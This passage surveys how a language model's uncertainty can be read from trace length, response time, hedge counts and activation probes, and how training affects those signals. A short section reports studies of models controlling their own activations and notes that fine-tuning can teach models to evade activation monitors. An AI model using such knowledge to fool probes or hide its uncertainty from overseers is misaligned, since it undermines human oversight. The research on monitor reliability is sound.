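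In the same runs, rewarding correct answers made stated confidence a worse signal and length a slightly better one. The larger models allow a second comparison, since Skywork-OR1 is R1-Distill after reinforcement learning without the length bias. Its length AUROC is 0.715, compared with 0.672 for R1-Distill. Stated confidence also improved in that case, so only the gain in length appears in both comparisons.

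### Length without reasoning training

Devic and colleagues concluded that reasoning training "fundamentally alters the relationship between trace length and accuracy". Althoubi tested this on MATH-500, which has 500 competition problems with open-ended answers, using the same eight models as in his study of repeated errors. Length had an average AUROC of 0.872 in the four reasoning models and 0.878 in the other four. The highest score was 0.929, for Google's Gemma-3-27B, which according to Althoubi has had no reasoning training. Before running the analysis, he had predicted in writing that length would be a stronger signal in the reasoning models, and he reports that this prediction failed.

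Two of the four models counted as non-reasoning are Qwen3 with its reasoning mode switched off. Their weights have been through reasoning training, so they provide little evidence about whether that training is necessary. The main evidence comes from the two Gemma models, which scored 0.893 and 0.929.

Althoubi attributes the disagreement to answer format. Across his benchmarks, length had an AUROC between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics and between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Multiple choice lowers the score of any signal, because a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. He derives a ceiling for this effect. If a model has accuracy *a* and a chance *c* of guessing right, and either knows an answer or guesses at random, it knows a share

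K = (a − c) ÷ (1 − c)

of the answers. The best possible AUROC is then

K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a

With four options and an accuracy of 55%, the model knows 40% of the answers and gets another 15% by luck. Even a signal that perfectly identified the known answers would reach an AUROC of only 40/55 + ½ × 15/55 = 0.86.

Format is probably not the whole explanation. All three of Althoubi's open-ended benchmarks are competition mathematics and neither of his multiple-choice ones is, so format and subject are confounded in his data. Devic and colleagues also used two datasets that ask for free-form answers. On one of them, TriviaQA, when both models stated their confidence in phrases, length scored 0.851 in OpenThinker2 but only 0.608 in the model without reasoning training.

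The results are compatible if length can signal doubt only where the length of a model's response can vary enough. On a competition problem, any model that writes out its solution will write more when the solution is long or goes astray. On a trivia question, a model without reasoning training replies in a few lines whether or not it knows the answer, and reasoning training adds text whose length can vary. Devic and colleagues show that this training can make length informative, though Althoubi shows that it isn't necessary on some tasks.

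Length also carried over poorly from one benchmark to others. Althoubi compared each signal's AUROC on MATH-500 with its AUROC on his other four benchmarks pooled together. Length fell in all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220, and had the largest drop of four signals in six of them. Part of this drop comes from the multiple-choice questions in the pool and their lower ceiling. Another part comes from pooling benchmarks whose typical lengths differ:

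| Benchmark | Mean tokens (Qwen3-8B with reasoning) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 16,058 | 72% |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 10,376 | 90% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 9,458 | 63% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 4,896 | 83% |

The model wrote longer reasoning traces on AMC than on GPQA-Diamond, but it answered far more of the AMC problems correctly. A rule that flags traces above 10,000 tokens would therefore flag many right answers on AMC and miss many wrong answers on GPQA-Diamond. An overseer needs a separate threshold for each kind of task, and so has to know which kind each question is.

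### Do hedges add anything to length?

Althoubi also tested whether hedges such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" carry information beyond response length. Counting them in Qwen3-8B's responses to MATH-500 gave an AUROC of 0.807. He then predicted each response's rank by hedge count from its length and kept only the difference between the actual and predicted ranks. The AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Dividing the count by length, a gentler correction, gave 0.611. He concludes that hedge counts, and by extension the forking tokens of Devic and colleagues, mostly measure length.

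This means the hedge count was of no further use in that test to an overseer who already knew the length. It does not show what causes what, because controlling for length also removes any doubt that acts through length. Suppose every "maybe" starts a new attempt of exactly 300 tokens. The hedge count is then the length divided by 300, so controlling for length leaves nothing of it, even though the hedges mark the points of doubt that made the trace long.

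The correction can also produce misleading scores. For Gemma-3-12B, it lowered the AUROC of hedge counts from 0.467 to 0.148, which would make extra hedges a strong sign of a right answer. If a model rarely hedges, its counts are nearly constant, and subtracting a prediction based on length leaves mostly length with the sign reversed. That would produce a very low AUROC even if the hedges carried no information.

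The ratio of hedges to checks might also matter. If a model writes "maybe" ten times and checks each guess, it may have resolved its doubts, but if it checks nothing, it has left them open. The ratio would distinguish the two traces even if they were equally long. Althoubi tested the number of hedges and their density, but not this ratio.

### Adding length without adding doubt

Newer models show the same association between length and error. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1 models with 24 to 31 billion parameters on four benchmarks. The median reasoning trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long for wrong answers as for right ones, depending on the benchmark. As a predictor of error, length had an average AUROC of 0.686, slightly above semantic entropy (0.678), which requires ten sampled answers per question.

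Other signals' scores could be due to length, so Braun and colleagues sorted the responses to each benchmark into ten bins by length and calculated the AUROC within each bin. The AUROC of length itself fell to 0.524, because the traces in a bin are about equally long. Average token entropy fell by only 0.015 and semantic entropy by 0.018, so these two carry information that length does not. TokUR, which adds up uncertainty over all tokens, fell by 0.094.

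Braun and colleagues then lengthened traces artificially. Gemma 4 first answered 24 simple questions, such as what color snow is, with an empty reasoning trace. They then replaced the empty trace with a counting sequence ("1, 2, 3, …") of up to 20,000 tokens and confirmed that the model would still give the same answer. Counting is irrelevant to the color of snow, but anyone who judged certainty by trace length would conclude that the model had become far less certain.

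Measures that add up uncertainty over tokens rose with the padding, because each extra token added a little. Averages fell because the padding was counting, which is very predictable. If a 100-token trace has an average entropy of 0.6 nats and someone adds 900 filler tokens at 0.01, the average drops to (60 + 9) ÷ 1,000 = 0.069 nats. The model then looks more certain by average entropy, even though the longer trace suggests more doubt. Two measures that don't average over the trace changed much less: the probability of the first generated token and a readout of the model's activations at the end of the trace.

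The test shows that a trace's length can change enormously without making the answer worse, at least on easy questions. It does not show that models pad their traces, because the experimenters wrote the padding. Nothing forces length to track doubt, so if training rewarded longer or shorter traces for their own sake, length could become a weaker signal of doubt without any loss of accuracy.

### Rewards for short and long traces

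Developers have a reason to reward short traces, since every token costs money. Some subtract a length penalty from the reward, some give no reward to responses over a fixed length, and some train the model to match a length the user chooses. In the last case, the length of a trace mainly reflects the user's request.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, studied the simplest versions. Let y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, L the length of the trace, and L_max the longest trace allowed, which was 6,144 tokens in their training runs. The rewards were

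short reward = y − L/L_max

long reward = y + L/L_max

When all the sampled answers to a question are right, GRPO can learn only from the length term. Suppose a group has two right answers, of 1,000 and 1,100 tokens. Their short rewards are 0.837 and 0.821, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1 and −1. In a group of two, a difference of 100 tokens thus has the same effect as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

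He and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3 with these rewards, and the results varied with size. Under the short reward, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's traces shrank gradually and then collapsed after about 35 steps, and its accuracy dropped. The 8-billion-parameter model's traces became shorter without much trouble. The 4-billion-parameter model's traces shortened at first, then grew again on average. Its correct responses kept getting shorter, but its incorrect ones became much longer, and more responses ended without a readable answer.

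That last case might even raise the AUROC of length, because right and wrong answers moved further apart in length. But many of the long responses had broken down, and an overseer can spot a missing answer without counting tokens. Under the long reward, traces in all three models grew almost to the limit, and the share with a readable answer fell to about 35–40% in the smallest and largest models. Length is little help in telling traces apart when they are all near the limit. Comparing early and late stages of training, He and colleagues also found more repetition in the longer traces, which suggests that the extra text was not extra reasoning.

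They also proposed a reward that adapts to each question. The algorithm splits the sampled responses into a shorter and a longer half, then penalizes length if the shorter half is more accurate and rewards it if the longer half is. On four mathematics benchmarks, the adaptive reward raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 52.7% to 57.4%, compared with 54.8% after ordinary GRPO. The adaptive reward also produced the shortest traces of all the methods tested.

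The accuracy gap between the two halves also roughly measures how well length separates right from wrong answers to the same question. On AIME 2025 problems that the 4-billion-parameter model could solve some of the time, the average gap was 56 percentage points after ordinary GRPO and 39 after the adaptive method. The adaptive method also produced a smaller gap on most of the other benchmarks. This is expected because its reward favors whichever length works better until the advantage is gone. However, these averages cover few problems and ignore which half was more accurate.

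Differences in length between questions seem to persist better through training. Before training, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote 2.9 times as many tokens on the hardest benchmark, where it was right 23% of the time, as on the easiest, where it was right 90% of the time. The ratio was 3.4 after ordinary GRPO, 3.3 after the adaptive method, and 3.8 after a method that penalizes length most on questions the model usually solves. It rose with every method in all three model sizes. Some of the increase may be an artifact, because the test runs cut traces off at 16,384 tokens, which lowers the pre-training average on hard problems. Still, even models trained to be brief wrote much more on benchmarks where they were likely to fail.

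Before any such training, the relation between length and accuracy among responses to the same question is nonlinear. He and colleagues sampled 64 responses per question and found that, on questions a model solved 25–75% of the time, accuracy was highest near the average length of its correct responses and fell for both shorter and longer ones. On easier and harder questions, length made little difference. A rule that treats shorter as better will therefore miss cases where an unusually short trace is a sign of error.

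None of these four studies reports the AUROC of length before and after training with a length reward. The evidence that such rewards weaken the signal is therefore indirect, and how much of the signal they remove is unknown.

### What response time adds

The time between a question and the end of the answer is roughly

time = wait in the queue + time to process the prompt + number of tokens × time per token

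A standard transformer performs about the same amount of computation for every token it writes, except that attention takes more as the text gets longer. It spends no more time on a word that is hard to predict than on an obvious one. Response time therefore reflects uncertainty almost entirely through the number of tokens, and the other terms in the formula are mostly noise.

Take a right answer with a 1,500-token trace and a wrong one with a 3,000-token trace, and two servers that run at different speeds. Without any queue, the times are:

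| Server speed | 1,500 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens per second | 15 s | 30 s |
| 40 tokens per second | 37.5 s | 75 s |

If each request is equally likely to go to either server, the shorter trace finishes first in three of the four combinations. In the fourth, it takes 37.5 seconds on the slow server, while the longer trace takes 30 seconds on the fast one. If all right answers had 1,500 tokens and all wrong ones 3,000, length would have an AUROC of 1 and response time only 0.75. Queueing can lower the AUROC of response time further, because even when both requests reach the fast server, the shorter trace finishes second if its request waits 16 seconds and the other doesn't wait.

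Speculative decoding, a technique for speeding up generation, makes the time per token depend on the text. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps those it accepts. Suppose a pass takes 50 milliseconds and the draft has four tokens. If the large model accepts all four, it adds one of its own and produces five tokens, or 100 per second. If it rejects the first, it produces only one, or 20 per second. Text therefore arrives faster where the two models agree. Slow stretches may reflect high entropy in the large model, but they can also occur where the large model is certain and the small one is wrong.

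In early exit, a network stops computing a token at an intermediate layer once a measure of its confidence in the prediction is high enough. Time per token therefore depends on that measure, much as a person's pause depends on how sure they are. But the timing has the same weaknesses as the measure, so the network can respond quickly when it is confident but wrong. With either technique, users see the differences only if the provider sends each token as soon as it is ready, and many services send text in larger chunks.

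### Hidden reasoning, effort settings and pauses

Response time is more useful when a provider hides the reasoning trace, because the delay before the first visible word gives a rough idea of how much the model wrote beforehand. If the model searches the web or runs code before it answers, the delay includes that time too. Some providers report the number of hidden tokens for billing, and that number is a better signal than the delay because server speed does not affect it.

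Settings can affect the length of a model's reasoning as much as doubt does. Many reasoning models let users choose how much effort the model should spend. In Althoubi's comparison, switching on Qwen3's reasoning mode multiplied the number of tokens by 4.2 in the smaller model and 4.9 in the larger one. That is as large as the biggest difference in length between right and wrong traces that Braun and colleagues measured. Lengths are therefore comparable only for the same model, the same setting and similar questions.

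A person waiting for a chatbot's reply usually knows none of this. People who judge a chatbot's pauses the way Brennan and Williams's listeners judged a speaker's would doubt good answers delayed by busy servers and trust bad ones that came quickly because the servers were idle. Others may take a long wait as a sign of careful work and trust the answer more.

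## Reading confidence from a model's internal activations

Entropy, trace length and response time describe a model's output. Someone who runs the model on their own computers can also record its activations and train a probe to read confidence from them. Users of a commercial chatbot can't do this because providers don't share the activations. Probes are therefore used mainly by developers and by researchers who study models with published weights.

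### How to build a correctness probe

A correctness probe estimates the chance that an answer is right. Building one takes four steps:

1. Run the model on a few thousand questions and save its activations at a chosen layer. The saved vector, h, can come from a single token, such as the last one before the answer, or from an average over many tokens.
2. Label each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
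3. Fit the formula p = sigmoid(w·h + b). Here w·h multiplies each number in h by a weight and adds up the results, b is a constant, and sigmoid(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability.
4. Test the probe on new questions.

Suppose each vector has only two numbers. A probe with w = (0.8, −0.5) and b = −0.3 turns the vector (2, 1) into 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8, and the sigmoid of 0.8 is 0.69. The penalty, the same logarithmic one as in pretraining, is 0.37 if the answer was right and 1.17 if it was wrong. Fitting adjusts w and b to minimize the average penalty, without changing the model's weights.

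Activation vectors contain thousands of numbers, so a probe can memorize its training examples. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) fitted a probe to Qwen2.5-7B's answers to trivia questions. Its AUROC fell from 1.000 on the answers used for fitting to 0.848 on questions it had not seen, and its ECE rose from at most 0.002 to 0.118. If a study samples several responses per question, all of them must go in either the fitting set or the test set, or the probe can score well by recognizing the question.

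Recording errors can also let parts of the model's answer leak into the data. Ghosh and colleagues wanted activations from before the model began its answer, but an early version of their software kept recording while the model wrote.

A probe's calibration also depends on which layer it reads. Kale (2027), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, found that probes on five open-weight models were usually best calibrated around layers 16 to 24 and often got worse in the final layers. Researchers who try many layers need separate data for choosing among them, since the best of 30 or 40 probes will look good partly by luck.

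### Frozen and refitted probes

A frozen probe keeps the w and b it had before the model was trained further. A refitted probe gets new values, fitted to the changed model's activations.

Suppose a model's activation vector is (2, 0) for right answers and (0, 0) for wrong ones. A linear probe with weights w = (1, 0) separates them perfectly. If further training changes the vectors to (0, 2) and (0, 0), the frozen probe gives every answer the same score, and its AUROC drops to 0.5. A refitted probe with w = (0, 1) restores the AUROC to 1. The information has moved to the second coordinate, but an overseer who tested only the frozen probe would wrongly conclude that it was gone.

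If the refitted probe also fails, the model has either lost the information or now stores it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. Refitting requires new answers labeled right or wrong, which an overseer may not have. Even if the refitted probe works well, that doesn't make the old one safe to keep using.

### Probes compared with stated confidence

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) tested probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained with a form of RLVR to predict news events. The model reads a question and news articles, reasons, and gives an answer with a probability. They ran the same tests on two general-purpose models from the GLM family.

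| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.758 | 0.756 | 0.093 | 0.044 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.287 | 0.054 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.691 | 0.783 | 0.255 | 0.102 |

In the forecasting model, the probe's calibration error was half that of the stated probabilities. When the model stated a probability of about 93%, it was right 70% of the time, and when it stated 75%, it was right only 44% of the time. But the probe was no better than the stated probabilities at telling right forecasts from wrong ones. It was also trained on thousands of forecasts with known outcomes, which were not used to correct the stated probabilities. Rescaling the stated probabilities with those outcomes might have closed much of the gap.

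In a test on competition mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues rescaled the stated confidence of a Qwen3-8B trained to state its confidence accurately. The rescaled confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe, with an ECE of 0.125 against 0.143. But the probe ranked the answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best signal that didn't use activations.

The probes on the GLM models ranked answers better than stated confidence did, but some of that advantage may come from reasoning traces that mention the answer or a probability before they end, which a probe can pick up. Without such traces, the AUROC advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, though the second figure was too uncertain to rule out zero.

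Kale found similar advantages for probes across factual, mathematical and logical questions. Probes of the activations after the answer had AUROCs 0.07 to 0.15 higher than stated confidence, and probes of the activations before the answer had AUROCs 0.05 to 0.11 higher. Ghosh and colleagues had probe scores, stated confidence and agreement among ten samples for 842 questions. On these questions, the probe separated right from wrong answers about 1.6 times as well as stated confidence, but only 0.8 times as well as agreement among the samples.

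### Information a probe can decode and information the model uses

A probe can decode information from activations that have no effect on the model's answer, just as a mechanic can judge an engine's speed from noise that doesn't turn the wheels.

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave small Qwen and Llama models chains of arithmetic problems in which they had replaced some earlier results with wrong ones, for example by adding 1 or multiplying by 10. A linear probe distinguished corrupted chains from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model, and scored above 0.91 on kinds of error missing from its training data. But the probe could not predict whether the error would make the final answer wrong, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53.

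In one test, the model redid the earlier step whenever the probe flagged an error. The probe then flagged 32–39% of corrupted chains instead of 96–100%, but accuracy did not improve to match. Goel and colleagues therefore claim "decodability, not causation". The activations may still carry information about the final answer, because the probe was trained to detect planted errors and one trained on failures might have done better. The models also solved only 23–31% of the clean problems, which left few correct answers for a planted error to spoil.

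To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change its activations and observe the effect. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this for stated confidence in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained, in order, a trivia question, the model's own earlier answer, a line break, and a request to rate its confidence. Activations at any token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so activations at the line break can depend on the question and answer but not on the request.

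Adding a "high confidence" vector to the activations at the line break raised the confidence the model later stated, and adding a "low confidence" vector lowered it. The same intervention one token later had no effect, although a probe could decode confidence there too. The researchers also inserted the line-break activations from a low-confidence question into the model's processing of a high-confidence one. This lowered its stated confidence, even though the question and answer in the prompt were unchanged.

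The model seems to evaluate its answer as soon as the answer is complete, then retrieve that evaluation when asked for a confidence rating. With a short prompt, Kumaran and colleagues prevented the token that produces the rating from using information at the line break after the answer, and the rating changed in about 21% of trials. Blocking that token's access to the question and answer instead changed the rating in only about 10% of trials, no more than a control did. With a longer prompt, blocking the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information reached the rating through the hundred or more tokens in between.

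Six measures of token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Stated confidence is therefore more than a guess made up on request or a report of token probabilities.

The same evaluation helps the model catch its mistakes. In Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Gemma 3 answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged whether each answer was right, and then answered again. It approved 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. The researchers tested how well three signals predicted which wrong answers it would reject:

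| Signal | AUROC for rejecting a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.48 |
| Stated confidence | 0.74 |
| Probe at the line break | 0.89 |

They also replaced the answer in the model's input with an uninformative average, after which the model could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought back about 74% of this ability. Restoring them at two later tokens brought back none, although a probe could predict the model's verdict from those tokens too. However, erasing only the line break's activations had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carried the same information.

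These results partly show what a model would lose if this signal were changed. The line break comes after the answer, so in principle training could alter the confidence recorded there without changing the answer. The model would lose only its later use of that record, which in this experiment was a second attempt that raised accuracy from 75.5% to 79.2%.

### What else predicts a right answer

A correctness probe learns whatever separates right answers from wrong ones in its training data. Long traces are more often wrong, some types of answer are easier to get right, and hard questions produce more errors. Activations reflect all three factors, so a probe can score well without detecting any evaluation by the model of its own answer.

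Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, measured how much information a probe adds beyond the text. Their probe on Qwen3's reasoning traces had an AUROC of 0.81 for both the 4-billion- and the 8-billion-parameter model. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. These features included how often the trace checked or abandoned earlier work, where the final answer appeared, and the number of sentences.

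Subhnil and colleagues decided in advance that a probe had to win by 0.05 to count as using information in the activations, and theirs fell short. Adding the probe's score to the eleven features still improved the prediction, so the activations contained information that those features lacked. But most of the probe's success could have come from properties visible in the text of the trace.

Ghosh and colleagues ran a similar check on probes that read activations before the model answered and predicted whether its sampled answers would disagree. On factual questions, these probes typically reached an AUROC of 0.65 in the first layer or two, but a classifier that used only word frequencies in the question did at least as well in 9 of 11 cases. On grade-school mathematics, the probes needed deeper layers to reach 0.65, and they beat the word classifier in all four cases. Probes that work in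 early layers may therefore be detecting the kind of question, so a probe that works only in deeper layers is better evidence of a result the network has computed.

The forecasting probe has the same weakness. A probe that detected only whether the articles contained the answer could rank the forecasts fairly well, because the model was right on 86–94% of questions whose articles contained the answer and on only 26–33% of the others. Sarfati and colleagues found that a probe at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76.

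As a control in their study of error correction, Kumaran and colleagues tested a classifier that used word frequencies and the lengths of the question and answer. It predicted the model's verdict on its answer with an AUROC of only 0.564, so these features can't explain the probe's much higher score. The probe did only slightly better than the classifier at predicting which corrections would succeed, scoring 0.614 compared with 0.585. There is stronger evidence that it can predict this from a version of the experiment in which the researchers supplied the wrong answers themselves, where the probe scored between 0.813 and 0.858.

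Even when activations contain extra information, the information a probe extracts depends on how researchers train it. Subhnil and colleagues divided wrong traces into ruined ones, where a single step had made a right answer almost unreachable, and recoverable ones, where the model could still have recovered at any point. Their correctness probe gave the ruined traces higher scores than the recoverable ones in 76% of comparisons for the larger model. A probe that used the same activations but different labels and a different training procedure did so in only 40%. At a cutoff of 50%, the correctness probe also failed to flag 81% of the ruined traces. Its overall calibration was still good because wrong traces were a minority of the data.

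### Three readings of a probe score

A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones better than any feature of the text could be measuring the chance that the answer is right, the model's commitment to it, or how well it agrees with the preceding text. These are usually correlated, so an ordinary benchmark can't show which one the probe measures.

Tran fitted a probe to each model's first answers, then applied it unchanged to the answers the model gave after a follow-up message from the user. When the user just asked again, Qwen2.5-7B was still wrong on 81 of the questions it had first answered wrongly. The probe's score on these rose by an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, although a measure of correctness should not have risen. On questions the probe had not seen in training, the rise was 0.32.

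The average score rose by 0.15 over all 200 questions, and the 81 persistent errors account for all of that rise (81 × 0.38 ÷ 200 = 0.15). The other scores hardly changed on average. This doesn't fit the explanation that the second turn only blurred the signal, which would have moved low scores up and high scores down. Tran concludes that in this model the score follows the answer the model keeps.

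The score also rose when the user supplied the right answer and the model adopted it, and fell when the user talked the model out of a right answer. A measure of correctness would change in the same way, so the evidence that the score measures commitment comes from the wrong answers that the model kept. The effect varied between models. Llama-3-8B showed a smaller rise on unseen questions, and in four other models the effect was close to zero, inconsistent or reversed.

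Pressure from a user can also change which signal is most useful. These are the AUROCs for Qwen2.5-7B before and after the user insisted on a wrong answer:

| Signal | First answer | After the user's message |
|---|---|---|
| Probe (unseen questions) | 0.848 | 0.649 |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.852 | 0.630 |
| Stated confidence | 0.564 | 0.729 |
| Probability of "true" when asked whether the answer is true | 0.852 | 0.862 |

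The two involuntary signals lost much of their value, while the two signals that come from asking the model about its answer improved or held steady. However, stated confidence started from a very low level, and these results come from one model on one set of trivia questions.

Kim, In and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, tested the third reading, agreement with the preceding text. They trained probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B as it used software tools over several steps, with only correct earlier steps in the training data. They then tested the probes on cases where the earlier steps contained an error and the next step either carried it forward or corrected it. The probes scored at or below chance because they tended to rate the step that continued the error above the one that corrected it. The test deliberately set correctness against agreement, so it shows which one the probes follow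 when the two conflict, but not how often they conflict in practice.

Agreement with the text could explain Tran's result too. By the second turn, the model's own wrong answer is part of the conversation, so repeating it fits the preceding text better than giving it the first time did. Tran planned to test this by rereading the answers without the conversation, but he couldn't reproduce the original activations closely enough to draw a conclusion.

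Goel and colleagues detected earlier errors almost perfectly from activations, so Kim and colleagues' probes probably failed to do so because of their training data. When every earlier step is correct, a step that fits the text is usually also right, so training doesn't require a probe to distinguish the two. Kim and colleagues improved their probe by adding a correction that was also trained on flawed histories. The correction used the model's attention patterns, which show how much each token draws on earlier ones. It raised the AUROC from 0.765 to 0.813 on one set of tool-use tasks.

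### Can a model change its activations on request?

A by-product of answering is involuntary in a stricter sense if the model can't change it when told to. Researchers still disagree about whether activations meet this standard.

Some studies have found that language models can control some of their activations. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) tested this with a method modeled on neurofeedback, in which people see a measurement of their own brain activity and try to change it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simpler test on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. When the model was told to think about aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence, its activations represented the concept more strongly than when it was told not to think about them.

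Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, objected that models might not need access to their activations to produce the neurofeedback result. A model shown kind sentences with one label and unkind sentences with another can produce the right activations just by writing another kind sentence. The researchers therefore had four models repeat a fixed sentence while trying to raise a score calculated from their activations. The effects were small and inconsistent across models and datasets.

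Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, tested whether models can control scores computed from their own activations. When models could choose their sentences, some moved their scores considerably, but sentences written by a different model moved the scores about as much. With the sentence fixed, seven of ten models showed no control and three shifted their scores by up to 2 points on a 100-point scale. None learned to lower the reading of a monitor for deception or similar behavior, though one could raise it. But they also cite earlier work in which models told not to think about a concept weakened its trace in their activations so much that probes usually missed it. Models seem to have more control when the instruction names what to change than when they have to discover it from a score.

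Models may also be unable to detect what is happening in their own activations. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tested whether eight open-weight models could report if researchers had altered their computation. None did better than chance, even though the information was present in their activations.

None of these experiments asked a model to look sure of a wrong answer while a correctness probe read its activations. The fixed-sentence studies included probes for truthfulness, but the models were repeating sentences rather than answering questions. The instructions also left the models' weights unchanged. Baldelli and colleagues note that fine-tuning can teach models to evade activation monitors, so a signal that a model can't change on request may still change under training.

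## Whether training on outputs removes the internal record of uncertainty

Most post-training rewards a model's answers and doesn't use a probe. Its effect on the output is well documented. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) found that when Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is trained with GRPO, its confidence rises toward 1 for both right and wrong answers. The activations that a probe reads might change much less than the output, or the training might damage them too.

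### Four possible outcomes

Suppose that before training, token entropy and a correctness probe both have an AUROC of 0.80, and that training lowers the AUROC of entropy to 0.60. Four different changes inside the network could accompany that drop:

| What happened to the information | Token entropy | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept but not expressed | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
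| Moved | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Weakened | 0.60 | 0.65 or less | 0.65 |
| Gone | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The two probes together can distinguish these cases, but entropy cannot. It is still hard to prove that the information is gone, because a linear probe at one layer can miss information that a non-linear probe or a probe at another layer would find.

Training also changes how often the model is right, which can distort a probe's accuracy. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning agents, corrects for this with a measure called recovery:

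recovery = (probe accuracy − share of the most common label) ÷ (1 − share of the most common label)

If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, a probe that labels every answer correct is 60% accurate and has a recovery of 0. A probe that is 80% accurate on the same questions has a recovery of 0.5, because it closes half the gap between 60% and 100%. The study also tests its probes on random play, because an agent's state is easy to guess when the agent stays in a few familiar states. A similar precaution for language models is to have the old and new versions read the same answers.

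### Why the information might survive or fade

A model needs only the order of the options to pick the most likely answer. It gives the same answer and gets the same reward whether the best option has a probability of 51% or 99%, so rewarding correct answers does nothing to preserve that difference. Later updates could overwrite it by accident. But it may still survive, because the network has to compare the options to rank them, and the size of the gap between them may be a by-product of that comparison.

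Training is more likely to preserve graded confidence if the model uses it to decide when to check a step, keep reasoning or abstain. Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma 3's internal confidence and showed that the model uses it to decide whether to abstain.

A model that must answer at once and is never allowed to abstain cannot use its confidence to decide whether to abstain or recheck its work, so the argument that training erases the internal record of uncertainty applies to it in full. A model that cannot abstain but writes a reasoning trace first can still earn more reward by rechecking doubtful steps. Training would then tend to preserve the record during the trace, but not after the final answer, when the model has nothing left to decide.

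When a model is rewarded for abstaining, the scoring determines how much of its internal record of uncertainty it needs to keep. Suppose it faces four equally common kinds of question, which it has a 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% chance of answering correctly. If its activations distinguish all four levels, a probe can reach an AUROC of 0.76 over its answers to all the questions. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −2 and abstaining 0, the model only has to distinguish chances above two thirds from those below. A probe that could detect only this distinction would still have an AUROC of 0.71. A fixed penalty thus preserves most of the ranking but lets the model lose the distinction between 90% and 70%. If the penalty varied and the prompt stated it, the model would need to distinguish all the levels.

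None of the training comparisons below isolates a reward for abstaining, so that prediction remains untested here.

### The May 2025 probe comparison

*Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct claim that training destroys the internal record of uncertainty. It compares reasoning models with their backbones, the corresponding models without reasoning. Some of the reasoning models were trained with supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and others with only one of the two.

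For each question in the TriviaQA dataset, they took the activations at the question's last token and labeled them by whether the model then answered correctly. They trained a probe, a classifier that predicts this label from the activations, and tested it on a random 20% of the questions held out from training. The table below shows the probe accuracies they reported, and its last column gives the models' own accuracy on TriviaQA, taken from another part of the paper. Each cell lists the backbone first and the reasoning model second.

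| Reasoning model | Training | Probe accuracy (%) | Model accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-Z1-32B | fine-tuning, then RL | 68.1 → 70.8 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | fine-tuning, then RL | 61.1 → 65.1 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| DeepMath-Zero | RL only | 54.5 → 34.4 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | RL only | 53.9 → 15.5 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | fine-tuning only | 63.2 → 47.2 | 63.2 → 47.2 |

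The probe's accuracy fell by 20.1 points for DeepMath-Zero, 38.4 for MiMo and 16.0 for the distilled Llama. Yao and colleagues concluded that these models had lost information about their uncertainty during post-training, and that their poor calibration therefore originated in their activations.

The figures do not support that conclusion. Nine of the ten probe accuracies are identical to the model's own accuracy. A probe that called every answer right would score close to the model's accuracy but would rarely match it exactly, because accuracy on a random fifth of the questions would typically differ from accuracy on the full set by about half a percentage point. Nine exact matches suggest that the paper may have printed the models' accuracies in place of the probes' scores. In either case, the drops of 20.1 and 16.0 points are drops in how often the models answered correctly.

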